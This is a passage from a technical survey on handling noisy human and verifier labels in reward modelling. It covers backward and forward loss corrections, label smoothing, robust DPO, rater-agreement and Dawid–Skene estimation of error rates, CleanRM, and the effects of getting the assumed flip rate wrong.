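| 0.45 | 25 | 100 |

The last column comes from Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on how much less reward the trained policy earns than the best one. The bound grows as 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so keeping it constant requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as when they are error-free. The proof applies to policies that adjust only the weights on a fixed set of features, and it assumes that the starting model's responses cover those features well. A large network trained end to end satisfies neither condition exactly, so the column is a guide to how the number of labels needed grows with the error rate, not a forecast for a particular model.

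Chowdhury and colleagues also point out that leaving out the division by 1 − 2ε doesn't change which policy minimises the loss, and that it keeps the variance small because ε(1 − ε) is never more than one quarter. But it shrinks the useful part of the gradient by the same factor as the noise, so their ratio doesn't change. The effect is the same as lowering the learning rate, which may make training smoother but cannot make up for having too few labels.

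### Correcting the reward instead of the loss

When a verifier's mark is used directly as the reward, there is no reward-model loss to correct, but the same two equations apply with rewards in place of losses. Wang, Liu and Li (2020) call the solution a surrogate reward in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*. If a good response should get a reward of 1 and a bad one 0, the surrogate is (1 − ρ0)/J for a good mark and −ρ0/J for a bad one. With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, these are 1.29 and −0.14, which average to 1 over truly good responses and 0 over truly bad ones.

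For rewards with more than two levels, Wang and colleagues arrange the error probabilities in a *reward confusion matrix* C, whose entry in row j and column k is the probability that true level j appears as level k. The surrogate rewards are C⁻¹R, where R lists the true levels. Continuous rewards must first be divided into intervals. In Pendulum, a simulated task in which the policy keeps a pole upright, they used 17 intervals.

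They prove that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action, still converges to the best policy when it trains on surrogate rewards. Their upper bound on the number of samples grows as 1/det(C)². With two reward levels, det(C) equals J, so the bound grows at the same rate as the number of labels needed when correcting a preference loss. With many levels, the bound becomes too loose to be useful. If 30% of rewards moved at random to one of 16 other levels, the bound would rise more than 200,000-fold, although the inverse matrix would increase differences between rewards by only about 50%.

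Wang and colleagues' experiments with CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, show that uncorrected errors can seriously harm learning even when J is positive. The true reward is +1 for every step until the pole falls or the cart strays too far, up to 200 steps, and the noise turns some of these rewards into −1. If 70% change, J is still 0.3, but the average reward per step is −0.4, so the policy does best by dropping the pole at once. Surrogate values of 5.67 for an observed +1 and −1 for an observed −1 restore the average to 1. On average, constant error rates shrink the true reward and add a constant to it. That constant makes no difference when a policy chooses between two single responses, but it adds up over the steps of an episode, so it matters when the policy can affect how long the episode lasts.

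At a noise level of 0.7, five learning algorithms scored between 12 and 57 on CartPole when trained with the noisy rewards. They scored between 87 and 195 with surrogate rewards computed from the known error rates, and did about as well when the rates were estimated during training. At a noise level of 0.1, the benefit was less consistent. The correction raised one algorithm's score from 187 to the maximum of 200 but lowered two others by 4 to 6 points, which may just be variation between runs.

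Wang and colleagues also trained policies on five Atari games with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Correction with known error rates raised the total score by 70% at a noise level of 0.1, by 120% at 0.3 and by 757% at 0.7. The 757% gain is so large mainly because the uncorrected policies scored almost nothing at that noise level. Even with correction, the total score was about a quarter lower at 0.7 than at 0.1. They usually ran training three times per game.

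Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the added variance by mixing the surrogate with the observed reward, which introduces some bias. They also tried averaging rewards over time. This often improved the surrogate's results on CartPole but did little without the surrogate, because an average of biased rewards is still biased.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues applied the symmetric correction to DPO and called the result robust DPO. They assume a known flip rate in their proofs and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. The correction also works with other preference losses and with an ordinary reward model, because the derivation doesn't depend on the form of the loss.

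Their main experiment asked a language model, GPT-2 large, to complete film reviews with a positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, from 0 to 1. The researchers kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, leaving 10,000 for training, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the mean true rewards were as follows:

| Method | Training the policy directly (DPO) | Training a reward model, then PPO |
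|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Noisy labels, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Noisy labels, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Noisy labels, backward correction | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The DPO version of the correction matched training on clean labels at a flip rate where its variance factor is 6, so the instability that the formula permits did not appear. But this test was close to the best case for the method because the flips were random, the researchers knew the flip rate, and the policy had to learn one simple property that was relevant to nearly every pair. The published spreads measure variation between generated reviews, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

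On HH-RLHF, with ε set to 0.1, the gains were smaller. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much each method raised the policy's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, relative to the starting model. For Llama-2-7b, robust DPO raised it by 51.2%, ordinary DPO by 45.8% and DPO with label smoothing by 39.2%. For GPT-2 large, the increases were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%, in the same order.

### Forward correction and label smoothing

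*Forward correction* leaves the loss function alone and changes the prediction that enters it. If the reward model gives A a probability p of being truly preferred, the probability that the recorded label favours A is

ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Training compares this second probability with the label. At ε = 0.2, a prediction of 0.74 becomes 0.644, and the loss is 0.440 if the label favours A and 1.033 if it favours B. The loss can only fall between 0 and −log ε, which is 1.61 here.

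*Label smoothing* treats a recorded preference as a probability of 1 − ε that the chosen response is better, so the loss is (1 − ε) times the loss on the recorded label plus ε times the loss on the reversed one. The numerator of the backward correction is the same except that it subtracts the second term, which widens reward differences to compensate for flips. Label smoothing adds that term and so narrows the differences further.

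Suppose that true raters prefer A 95% of the time and ε = 0.2, so A wins 77% of recorded votes. The last column below gives the probability each method converges to with unlimited labels. The middle columns show how strongly one label moves the reward difference when the model's prediction is 0.95. A positive number means the move is toward the recorded label.

| Loss | Label agrees with the model | Label contradicts the model | Final probability for A |
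|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Backward correction | 0.38 | 1.28 | 0.95 |
| Forward correction | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Label smoothing | −0.15 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Both corrections arrive at the true probability, but they treat surprising labels differently. Under forward correction, a label that contradicts a confident model has little effect because, given the model's prediction, the label was probably flipped. Backward correction gives the same label more weight than the ordinary loss does and relies on other labels to cancel its effect. Forward correction should therefore be steadier when there are few labels. However, under forward correction, a model that is confidently wrong early in training will learn slowly from the correct labels that contradict it.

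With enough labels and a sufficiently flexible model, the forward loss has its minimum at the true preference probabilities. Chowdhury and colleagues object that this loss is biased, which is true of its value, because its average over flips differs from the clean loss. Their objection to smoothing is stronger, because smoothing moves the minimum. In their film-review experiment, with ε = 0.4, smoothing would pull even a unanimous true preference down to a probability of 0.52, which may explain why it did worse than ordinary DPO. Smoothing did help when they trained a separate reward model, perhaps because PPO depends more on the order of the rewards than on their size.

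Smoothing is better understood as a limit on overfitting. With one label per pair and ε = 0.2, it stops increasing the reward difference at 1.39, while the other three losses keep increasing it without limit. Smoothing does not identify which labels are wrong, so it applies the same limit to correct and flipped labels. The same formula can also express real doubt about a close comparison. *Beyond Binary Preferences* describes earlier work that set the target to values such as 0.95 for a strong preference and 0.65 for a negligible one, and criticises these numbers as arbitrary.

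In an early test, Lee and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot from 500 comparisons by their mistaken teacher, which flips 10% of labels. They replaced each label y with 0.9y + 0.05 and called the gains over five runs marginal. They took these numbers from Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. Using them to adjust the prediction would be forward correction, but Lee and colleagues adjusted the label, which is smoothing with ε = 0.05, half the teacher's actual flip rate. The result is therefore evidence against a mild form of smoothing but provides little evidence about forward correction.

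### When the order survives without correction

When labels are flipped at the same rate in both directions, an uncorrected model trained on enough of them still prefers the right response in every pair. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that the majority label also stays the same when the flip rate varies between examples, as long as the rate is always below one half and doesn't depend on the true label.

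Flipped labels make preferences look weaker. At ε = 0.2, a true probability of 0.95 becomes 0.77, which cuts the fitted reward difference from 2.94 to 1.21. A true probability of 0.60 becomes 0.56, and the difference falls from 0.41 to 0.24. Strong preferences shrink proportionally more than weak ones, and no observed preference probability can exceed 0.80.

This shrinkage may not matter for a system that generates several responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward, because only the order of the rewards affects the choice. It does matter in the usual form of policy training, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by the exponential of their reward difference. This factor is 19 with the true difference and 3.3 with the shrunken one. A smaller penalty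 weight could make up for the shrinkage on average, but not for strong and weak preferences at once.

Varying flip rates can also reverse the order of preference strengths. Suppose the true probability is 0.9 on a difficult pair with a 30% flip rate and 0.8 on an easy pair with a 5% flip rate. The observed probabilities are 0.66 and 0.77, so the weaker preference looks stronger. Menon and colleagues show that, in general, the noise preserves only whether a probability is above or below one half. It also preserves the order across examples under stricter conditions, roughly that errors become more frequent as the true probability approaches one half and that any difference between the two error rates changes in a consistent direction. Human mistakes on close calls may follow this pattern, but errors on a difficult proof with a definite answer do not.

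Unequal error rates can reverse the recorded preference, even when neither rate is above one half. Suppose 60% of true preferences favour a short answer. Raters record 30% of these as favouring the long answer, and 10% of the rest as favouring the short one. The short answer then wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 46% of recorded votes. An uncorrected reward model would score the long answer higher, and more labels would make that result more certain. The correction gives (0.46 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.30 − 0.10) = 0.60, the true share. The designer needs both error rates here, because correcting with the overall flip rate of 22% would still leave the long answer ahead.

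These results assume unlimited labels and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern. Menon and colleagues cite a result by Long and Servedio (2008) in which random flips at an equal rate reduce a linear classifier to close to guessing. The classifier cannot fit each example separately, so the flipped ones distort its single boundary. A large neural network has the opposite problem, because it can fit each flipped label. Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review experiment is consistent with this explanation, since random flips at 40% leave the majority preference intact, but ordinary training did much worse than training on clean labels.

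### A comparison with uneven errors

Pan and colleagues compared several corrections in their 2026 CleanRM experiments, where the labels mark single responses as good or bad and the error rate varies from example to example. They used a separate model's scores to set each label's chance of being flipped, and tested on clean labels. The table gives R², the share of variation in the clean labels that the reward model explains. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average.

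| Training loss | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Forward, shared rates, no clean labels | −0.100 | 0.403 | 0.684 |
| Backward, one shared rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Forward, separate rates per example | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| Backward, separate rates per example | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

All of the corrections use estimated rates. Using separate rates instead of one shared rate improved backward correction by 0.06 to 0.24. With the same separate rates, backward correction beat forward correction by a smaller margin, 0.04 to 0.11. The two rows with shared rates aren't a fair comparison of forward and backward correction, because they used different methods to estimate the rate and the forward version had no clean labels.

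Backward correction's advantage is surprising given its high variance. Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage to the bias that forward correction introduces when it passes predictions through a nonlinear function. Their setup also suited backward correction, because they used early stopping and a small network for the final prediction. Their full method did not have the lowest mean absolute error on any of the three datasets, and on PKU-SafeRLHF the simple forward correction did slightly better (0.098 against 0.105). But when labels are only good or bad, a model can lower its absolute error by pushing uncertain predictions to 0 or 1, so R² better measures whether its probabilities are right.

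TrainRef, a method that uses clean labels without modelling how the errors arise, also did well without a known error rate. It scored 0.291, 0.470 and 0.771, which was better than forward correction with separate rates on all three datasets but below the backward version. Pan and colleagues simulated the flips and were testing their own method, so these rankings may not carry over to real label errors, whose rates cannot be taken from a simulation.

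## Estimating the error rate

The corrections described so far need an error rate, which labels alone usually cannot supply. For a given response x, the earlier formula for observed labels becomes

P(marked good | x) = ρ0(x) + J(x) × P(truly good | x), where J(x) = 1 − ρ0(x) − ρ1(x).

Labels can be used to estimate only the left side. The right side has three unknowns: the two error rates and the probability that the response is truly good. If raters mark 66% of answers in a certain style as good, the true share may be 66% with no labelling errors, 80% with ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, or 100% with ρ1 = 0.34. More labels of the same kind would make the 66% estimate more precise but would not help distinguish between these explanations.

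### Assumptions that stand in for data

Methods that use one label per example have to assume something about the true labels. Pan and colleagues review several such assumptions in the CleanRM paper. A common one is that all examples share the same two error rates and that some kinds of response are almost always good. If raters mark the best kind good only 80% of the time, a method that assumes this will estimate ρ1 at 20%. But if only 90% of those responses are truly good and ρ0 is 10%, the real ρ1 is about 12%. Another assumption is that similar responses have the same true label, so disagreement between their labels reveals errors.

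The Bradley–Terry formula can also be used to estimate the error rate for preference pairs. In the earlier example, a rater preferred A to B, B to C and A to C, each in 90% of labels. Under the formula, no set of rewards can produce those figures if the labels contain no errors, but perfectly clear true preferences with 10% of labels flipped produce them exactly. This estimate depends on the formula correctly describing how preferences add up.

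Assumptions matter more as the number of unknown error rates grows. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison its own weight w, the probability that the label matches the true preference. Any reward function can then fit every label, because the method can treat those that contradict it as flipped. The paper therefore assumes that most comparisons are reliable and penalises exceptions. A weight of one half is also ambiguous, because either a genuine tie or an unreliable label can produce it.

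### Agreement between raters

If several raters label the same example and err independently, their agreement reveals the error rate. Two raters with flip rate ε agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = (1 − ε)² + ε², which gives ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2.

Agreement of 68% therefore implies a flip rate of 20%. By the same formula, the 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's labelers implies 16%, and the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers implies 25%.

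The Anthropic figure also assumes that researchers and crowd workers err equally often. If their flip rates, ε₁ and ε₂, differ, the agreement rate a determines only the product (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂) = 2a − 1. If the researchers never erred, the crowd workers' flip rate would be 37%.

With a third rater, the designer can estimate each rater's flip rate. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of pairs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Then (1 − 2ε_A)(1 − 2ε_B) is 0.48, (1 − 2ε_A)(1 − 2ε_C) is 0.32, and (1 − 2ε_B)(1 − 2ε_C) is 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2ε_A)² = 0.64, so A's flip rate is 10% if 1 − 2ε_A is 0.8. The same calculation gives 20% for B and 30% for C. But 1 − 2ε_A could also be −0.8, which would make the flip rates 90%, 80% and 70%. Both sets of flip rates produce the same agreement rates, so the designer must assume that the raters are right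 more often than wrong.

Shared mistakes make the estimate too low. Suppose a confidently stated falsehood fools every rater on 10% of pairs, and the raters err independently 10% of the time on the rest. Any two raters would then agree on 83.8% of pairs, which implies a flip rate of 9%, but 19% of the labels would be wrong. Adding raters would not reveal the shared errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the term "correlated rater state bias" for one possible cause, in which working conditions push many raters' judgments the same way. Model judges are especially likely to share mistakes, as Kohli's finding about the nine leading judges suggests.

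Near-ties make the estimate too high. Two raters would also agree on 68% of pairs if they made no errors but 64% of the pairs were exact ties, on which they chose at random. Correcting the labels for a 20% flip rate would then exaggerate the reward differences. A third label per pair can't distinguish random flips from ties, because three raters would be unanimous on 52% of pairs in either case. Five raters would be unanimous on 33% of pairs with random flips and 40% with ties, so a designer needs many pairs with five labels each to tell the two apart.

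For the same reason, an error rate estimated on one set of pairs may not apply to another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models the probability of a correct label as depending on the rater's ability and the difference between the responses. It also finds that responses to different prompts differ more in reward, on average, than responses to the same prompt. The same raters should therefore make fewer errors when they compare responses to different prompts.

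### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

The Dawid–Skene algorithm, published in 1979, extends the three-rater calculation to raters with separate false-positive and false-negative rates. It estimates the unknown true labels together with each rater's reliability. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the algorithm's two alternating steps, which are an instance of expectation–maximization (EM), a general method for fitting models with unobserved quantities.

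The algorithm starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each rater's error rates as if the guess were right. For example, a rater's ρ1 is the share of supposedly good responses that the rater marked bad. With those rates, the algorithm recalculates the probability that each response is good:

P(truly good | all marks) ∝ π × the product, over raters, of P(that rater's mark | truly good),

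where π is the estimated share of good responses overall. It does the same for "truly bad" and scales the two results to add up to 1. These probabilities become the new guess, and the steps repeat until the numbers settle.

Suppose half of all responses are good, one rater errs 10% of the time and two others err 40% of the time. The careful rater marks a response good and the other two mark it bad. The product for "good" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072, and for "bad" it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The response is therefore good with probability 0.8, although the majority marked it bad. When the algorithm next updates the error rates, this response counts as 0.8 of a good response and 0.2 of a bad one.

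The algorithm assumes that raters err independently given the true label, and that each rater's error rates are the same on every example. Shared mistakes and varying difficulty therefore affect it just as they affect simple agreement. It also needs at least three raters. For good-or-bad labels, two raters can produce four combinations of marks, which give three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns (π and two error rates per rater). With three raters, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns.

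*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to classifications of code comments by only two language models. It started the algorithm from 400 human labels and added a prior assumption that each model is usually right. The labels and the assumption have to supply the information that a third rater would provide, and they don't remove the mistakes that the two models share.

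In a test with simulated annotators, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that Dawid–Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. A simpler vote that weighted each annotator by a single reliability score barely improved on majority vote. Dawid–Skene's lead shrank to 3.0–3.5 points without adversarial annotators and grew to 8.7–10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false ones, because estimating the two error rates separately helps most when they differ. The simulated votes were independent, so the test does not show how much of this advantage would remain if annotators made the same mistakes.

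*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes two later methods that model annotators differently. MACE assumes that an annotator either gives the true label or answers without regard to it, which makes it well suited to detecting spammers. GLAD adds the difficulty of each item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* gives a version of GLAD in which the probability of a correct label is 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with α = 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1 and 55% on one with β = 0.1.

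A few checked labels can also calibrate an estimate based on agreement between workers. *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (2024) first measures how closely each worker's answers match those of others who labelled the same items. It then fits a straight line from these similarity scores to the workers' accuracy on items labelled by an auditor. The similarity scores use all the data, but the audit is needed to convert them into accuracies.

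### Rater reliability with one label per pair

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so Dawid–Skene has no repeated votes to compare. A reward model can fill this gap by connecting different pairs. If a rater's choices keep contradicting the rewards inferred from everyone else's choices, that rater is probably unreliable. Two formulas are common for rater s and reward difference Δ, with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)):

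- Crowd-BT, an extension of Bradley–Terry from 2013, gives the rater a flip rate ε_s, so the probability of choosing the better response is (1 − ε_s) σ(Δ) + ε_s σ(−Δ).
- The Boltzmann-rational model multiplies the reward difference by a competence β_s, so the probability is σ(β_s Δ).

These formulas differ most when one response is clearly better. A rater with a 20% flip rate and a rater with a competence of 0.5 both choose the better response about 73% of the time when Δ is 2. When Δ is 6, the first chooses it 80% of the time and the second 95%. A flip rate describes slips well, and a competence describes difficulty telling close options apart.

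*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal et al., 2026) estimates competence and rewards together, without a clean set, using an EM algorithm called BoRaEM. Competence runs from −1 for a worker who reverses the true preference, through 0 for one who answers at random, to 1 for an ideal annotator. The algorithm alternates between updating competence and updating rewards. With the rewards fixed, it raises its estimate of a worker's competence if the items the worker chose have higher rewards than those the worker rejected. With competence fixed, it refits the rewards, giving less weight to workers whose competence is near zero.

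This model can estimate only how reliable workers are relative to one another. Doubling every reward and halving every competence leaves all predicted choices unchanged, so Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by convention. The estimates therefore can't show whether the best worker makes mistakes or merely faces close comparisons.

On real data, the gain over ignoring reliability was small. In one dataset, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two faces was older, and the true ages were known. BoRaEM ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, against 79.01% for plain Bradley–Terry. The people who collected the data had already removed workers who failed easy questions, so little unreliability was left to correct. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, BoRaEM scored 69.59%, Crowd-BT 70.02% and plain Bradley–Terry 68.04%. When Shejole and colleagues added enough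 artificial spammers to the face data to make up 44.4% of workers, plain Bradley–Terry deteriorated substantially and BoRaEM much less.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, apply the Boltzmann formula to reinforcement learning for simulated robots. Their method, TriTrust, trains a neural reward model and gives every rater a trust value. This value becomes negative for a rater who consistently prefers the worse behaviour, and the method then reverses that rater's labels. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the comparisons determine rewards and trust values up to a shared scale and an added constant if the raters' sets of comparisons overlap enough. The scale can be negative, so reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value fits the data equally well.

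Agreement rates could not exclude this mirror image, which here would train a robot to do the opposite of its task. TriTrust avoids it by starting all rewards at zero and all raters at equal trust, so the majority determines the direction of the first update. It found the right direction in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one adversary, but in none with one reliable rater and three adversaries. When Hosseini and colleagues instead started from large random rewards, only 36% of the runs with a reliable majority succeeded.

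In the TriTrust robot experiments, each simulated rater labelled different pairs, so the data lacked the overlap that the proof requires. The shared reward network still connected the raters, and TriTrust outperformed methods that weight all raters equally or filter individual labels when one rater in four was adversarial. Hosseini and colleagues describe two related methods for language models. RE-PO estimates annotator reliability and the correctness of each label with an EM-style procedure, and RGPO scales policy updates by reliability-weighted agreement.

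All of these methods measure reliability against a consensus, so a rater whose values differ from the majority's looks the same as one who makes mistakes. A rater with opposite values looks like an adversary, and TriTrust would count that person's votes in reverse. Designers who want to preserve these differences therefore need to group raters by their values before estimating reliability.

### Repeated rewards in control tasks

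A policy controlling a simulated robot receives a reward at every step, so similar situations recur many times. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, use this repetition to learn the errors in the rewards while the policy trains. They divide the range of rewards into intervals. A neural network, the distributional reward critic, takes the robot's state, its action and the next state as input and predicts how often the observed reward will fall in each interval.

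The method treats the most probable interval as the true one and shifts the observed reward into it. Suppose the observed reward is 7.4, but rewards in similar situations fall most often between 2 and 3. The method subtracts five, the distance between the two intervals, and gets a corrected reward of 2.4. This recovers the true value exactly if errors move rewards by whole intervals, which is how Chen and colleagues generate most of their errors.

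A basic version of the critic needs the reward range and the number of intervals in advance. The general version estimates the range from recent rewards and trains several critics with different numbers of intervals. The prediction loss grows with the number of intervals until that number matches the one the error process uses, then levels off, so the method looks for the point where the loss stops growing. Both versions give more weight to observations far from the predicted interval. Otherwise the critic would fit the mediocre rewards that dominate early training and miss the rare good ones.

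Chen and colleagues tested four simulated robots with three different interval counts and four noise levels, from 10% to 70% of rewards moved at random. The basic version's score, averaged over 50 runs, was the best or within 5% of the best in 44 of the 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best competing method. The general version also won or tied in 44 settings against methods that need no prior information. With other kinds of noise, such as random Gaussian errors, it won or tied in 10 of 12 comparisons, but its advantage was smaller.

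Taking the most probable interval works only if the true one remains the most common. With six intervals and 70% of rewards moved, the true interval still receives 30% and each of the others 14%. With 16 intervals, each of the others receives under 5%, so the true one stands out more. Scores were also higher with more intervals. For a hopping robot at 70% noise, the basic version scored 1,966 with six intervals and 2,774 with 16, compared with 1,334 and 1,570 without correction. If errors sent 60% of rewards to the same wrong interval, the critic would treat that interval as the true one. With only two possible rewards, the method would fail once more than half were flipped.

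The experiments also show that a correction can do harm even when the error rates are known. The surrogate reward of Wang, Liu and Li was given the true confusion matrix but did worse than no correction on two of the four robots. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons: the surrogate depends only on the observed reward and cannot average over similar situations, and they did not tune a scaling setting that strongly affects it.

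### Learning separate rates from a clean set

A clean set lets us estimate the error rate directly, because we can compare each rater's label with the truth. If 100 checked responses are truly good and raters marked 20 of them bad, the estimate of ρ1 is 20%, with a standard error of 4 points. This is enough when all responses share one rate. Estimating ρ0(x) and ρ1(x) for each response is harder, because most responses have one noisy label and no clean one.

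CleanRM, published in October 2026, estimates these separate rates for pointwise labels. Its authors write μ(x) for ρ1(x) and ν(x) for ρ0(x). The method has two stages, and the first trains a rate estimator:

1. A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers that represents its content. A small network reads this representation and predicts ρ0(x) and ρ1(x).
2. The method converts the observed label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into a recovered label (r − ρ0(x)) / (1 − ρ0(x) − ρ1(x)). This is the surrogate reward from the previous section, which is 1.29 for a good mark and −0.14 for a bad one when the rates are 0.1 and 0.2.
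3. It compares the noisy examples, with their recovered labels, to the clean set. Optimal transport, a method for measuring the distance between two collections of data, finds the cheapest way to match them. Matching two examples costs more if their labels differ or their content differs.
4. Training adjusts the predicted rates to lower the total cost of the match, and the steps repeat.

The cost includes content because matching on labels alone could give the right overall share of good responses while pairing unrelated responses, such as recipes and legal advice. In the second stage, CleanRM puts the estimated rates into the backward-corrected loss and trains the reward model on the noisy examples.

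Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is unbiased if it uses the true error rates. They also prove that the estimated rates approach the true ones if the recovered labels for each kind of response come to match the true labels. The second proof averages the recovered label over possible errors, but in training each response has a single label, whose recovered value is 1.29 or −0.14 where the true label is 1 or 0. The recovered labels therefore cannot match the true ones exactly unless the estimated rates are zero, so the proof describes an idealised version of the procedure.

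The clean set must also resemble the noisy data. Pan and colleagues suggest getting clean labels through targeted expert audits, but an audit that targets doubtful responses would include too few good ones. The estimator could then wrongly attribute the noisy data's higher share of positive labels to false positives.

In the simulated-error experiments described earlier, Pan and colleagues derived the true labels from the ratings in three public datasets and kept 5% of the training labels clean. HelpSteer has about 37,000 rated responses, so 5% is somewhat under 1,900 labels. On this dataset, CleanRM reached an R² of 0.343, compared with −0.187 without correction and 0.100 with one global error rate. The global version used the same number for ρ0 and ρ1, so part of CleanRM's advantage over it may come from separating the two kinds of error rather than from letting them vary between responses.

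CleanRM's mean absolute error on HelpSteer was less impressive, at 0.163. Half of the 20 other corrections did better, and NDX, which uses no clean labels, reached 0.076. As the previous section explained, this measure favours predictions close to 0 or 1. But NDX also had a higher R² (0.258) than three methods that use clean labels (0.076 to 0.119), so having a clean set doesn't guarantee a better reward model.

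The size of the clean set mattered less than expected. On UltraFeedback, CleanRM kept an R² above 0.47 with a fifth of its usual clean labels and an error rate of 20%, compared with 0.483 in the main experiment. Adding clean labels stopped helping at about 60% of the usual number.

The better rewards also improved the policies trained on them. Pan and colleagues used reward models fitted to PKU-SafeRLHF to train the language model Qwen3-8B, then tested it on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests for harmful content. A judge model rated 79.4% of its responses safe with CleanRM, 74.9% with TrainRef (the strongest alternative), and 66.5% without correction. Pan and colleagues leave preference pairs to future work.

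### Correcting with the wrong rate

An estimated rate is never exactly right, and its errors carry over into the reward. Suppose the true flip rate is ε and the designer assumes ε̂. Averaged over flips, the backward-corrected loss on a pair becomes

Suppose each binary label is reversed with probability ε, and the training loss is corrected using an estimate ε̂, with both rates below 1/2. The correction is designed so that the expected loss equals the loss on the true label when ε̂ = ε. In general, the expected corrected loss is (1 − δ) × loss on the true label + δ × loss on the reversed label, where δ = (ε − ε̂) / (1 − 2ε̂). If the estimate is too low, δ is positive, and the expected loss is the same as if a fraction δ of the labels were still reversed. If the estimate is too high, δ is negative, and the correction subtracts too much of the loss on the reversed label.

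If ε̂ is too low, δ is positive, and training is equivalent on average to using labels with a smaller flip rate. For example, assuming a rate of 10% when the true rate is 20% leaves an effective flip rate of 12.5%. If ε̂ is too high, δ is negative and the correction exaggerates preferences.

Errors in the two directions have unequal effects. If raters truly prefer A 90% of the time and the flip rate is 20%, A wins 74% of recorded votes. With unlimited labels, the correction then gives:

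| Assumed flip rate | Estimated preference for A | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.15 | 0.84 | 1.68 |
| 0.20 (correct) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 3.89 |

Understating the error rate by 5 points lowers the estimated reward difference by 0.5, while overstating it by 5 points raises the estimate by 1.7. If the assumed rate is above 26%, the estimated preference exceeds 1 and no finite reward difference fits. A designer who is unsure of the rate therefore has reason to choose a value at the low end of the plausible range.

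The error rate needs to be estimated more precisely when the labels are noisier. For this pair, an error of one percentage point in the assumed flip rate shifts the estimated preference by about 1.3 points when the flip rate is 20%, and by about 4 points when it is 40%. Auditing 400 labels estimates a 40% flip rate with a standard error of 2.4 points, which makes the estimated preference uncertain by about 10 points.

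If labeling errors are equally likely in both directions, a wrong estimate of the error rate still leaves the right response ahead in each pair, as long as the estimate is below one half. If the two rates differ, a wrong estimate can put the wrong response ahead. In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred the short answer, but 30% of their votes were recorded for the long one, while 10% of the other raters' votes were recorded for the short one. If the designer knows the 10% rate but estimates the 30% rate at less than 18%, the corrected reward model still scores the long answer higher.

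When error rates vary between responses, misestimating them can also reverse the order of the responses. The technical style discussed earlier is good more often than the plain one (80% against 60%) but is marked good less often (50% against 52%), because its ρ1 is 0.4 and the plain style's is 0.2. For both styles, ρ0 is 0.1. Applying a shared ρ1 of 0.3 gives estimates of 67% for the technical style and 70% for the plain one, so the worse style stays ahead. No shared pair of rates with positive J could change the order, because the same formula applies to both styles. Separate rates can restore the correct order, but if the estimator wrongly gives the plain style a ρ1 of 0.4 as well, that style's estimate rises to 84%, above the technical style's 80%.

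Responses whose false-negative rate is overestimated receive too much reward, so the policy can learn to produce more of them. As it does, estimates from the original clean set may also become outdated, so some methods keep re-checking a sample of rejected responses during training.

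## Finding individual wrong labels

The corrections described so far adjust the loss for errors on average, without identifying which labels are wrong. Other methods compare each label with a model's prediction or other evidence, then keep it, drop it, reverse it or reduce its weight. These methods can work with a rough estimate of the error rate, or none, but the model has to be right more often than the labels it overrules.

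### Why wrong labels stand out early in training

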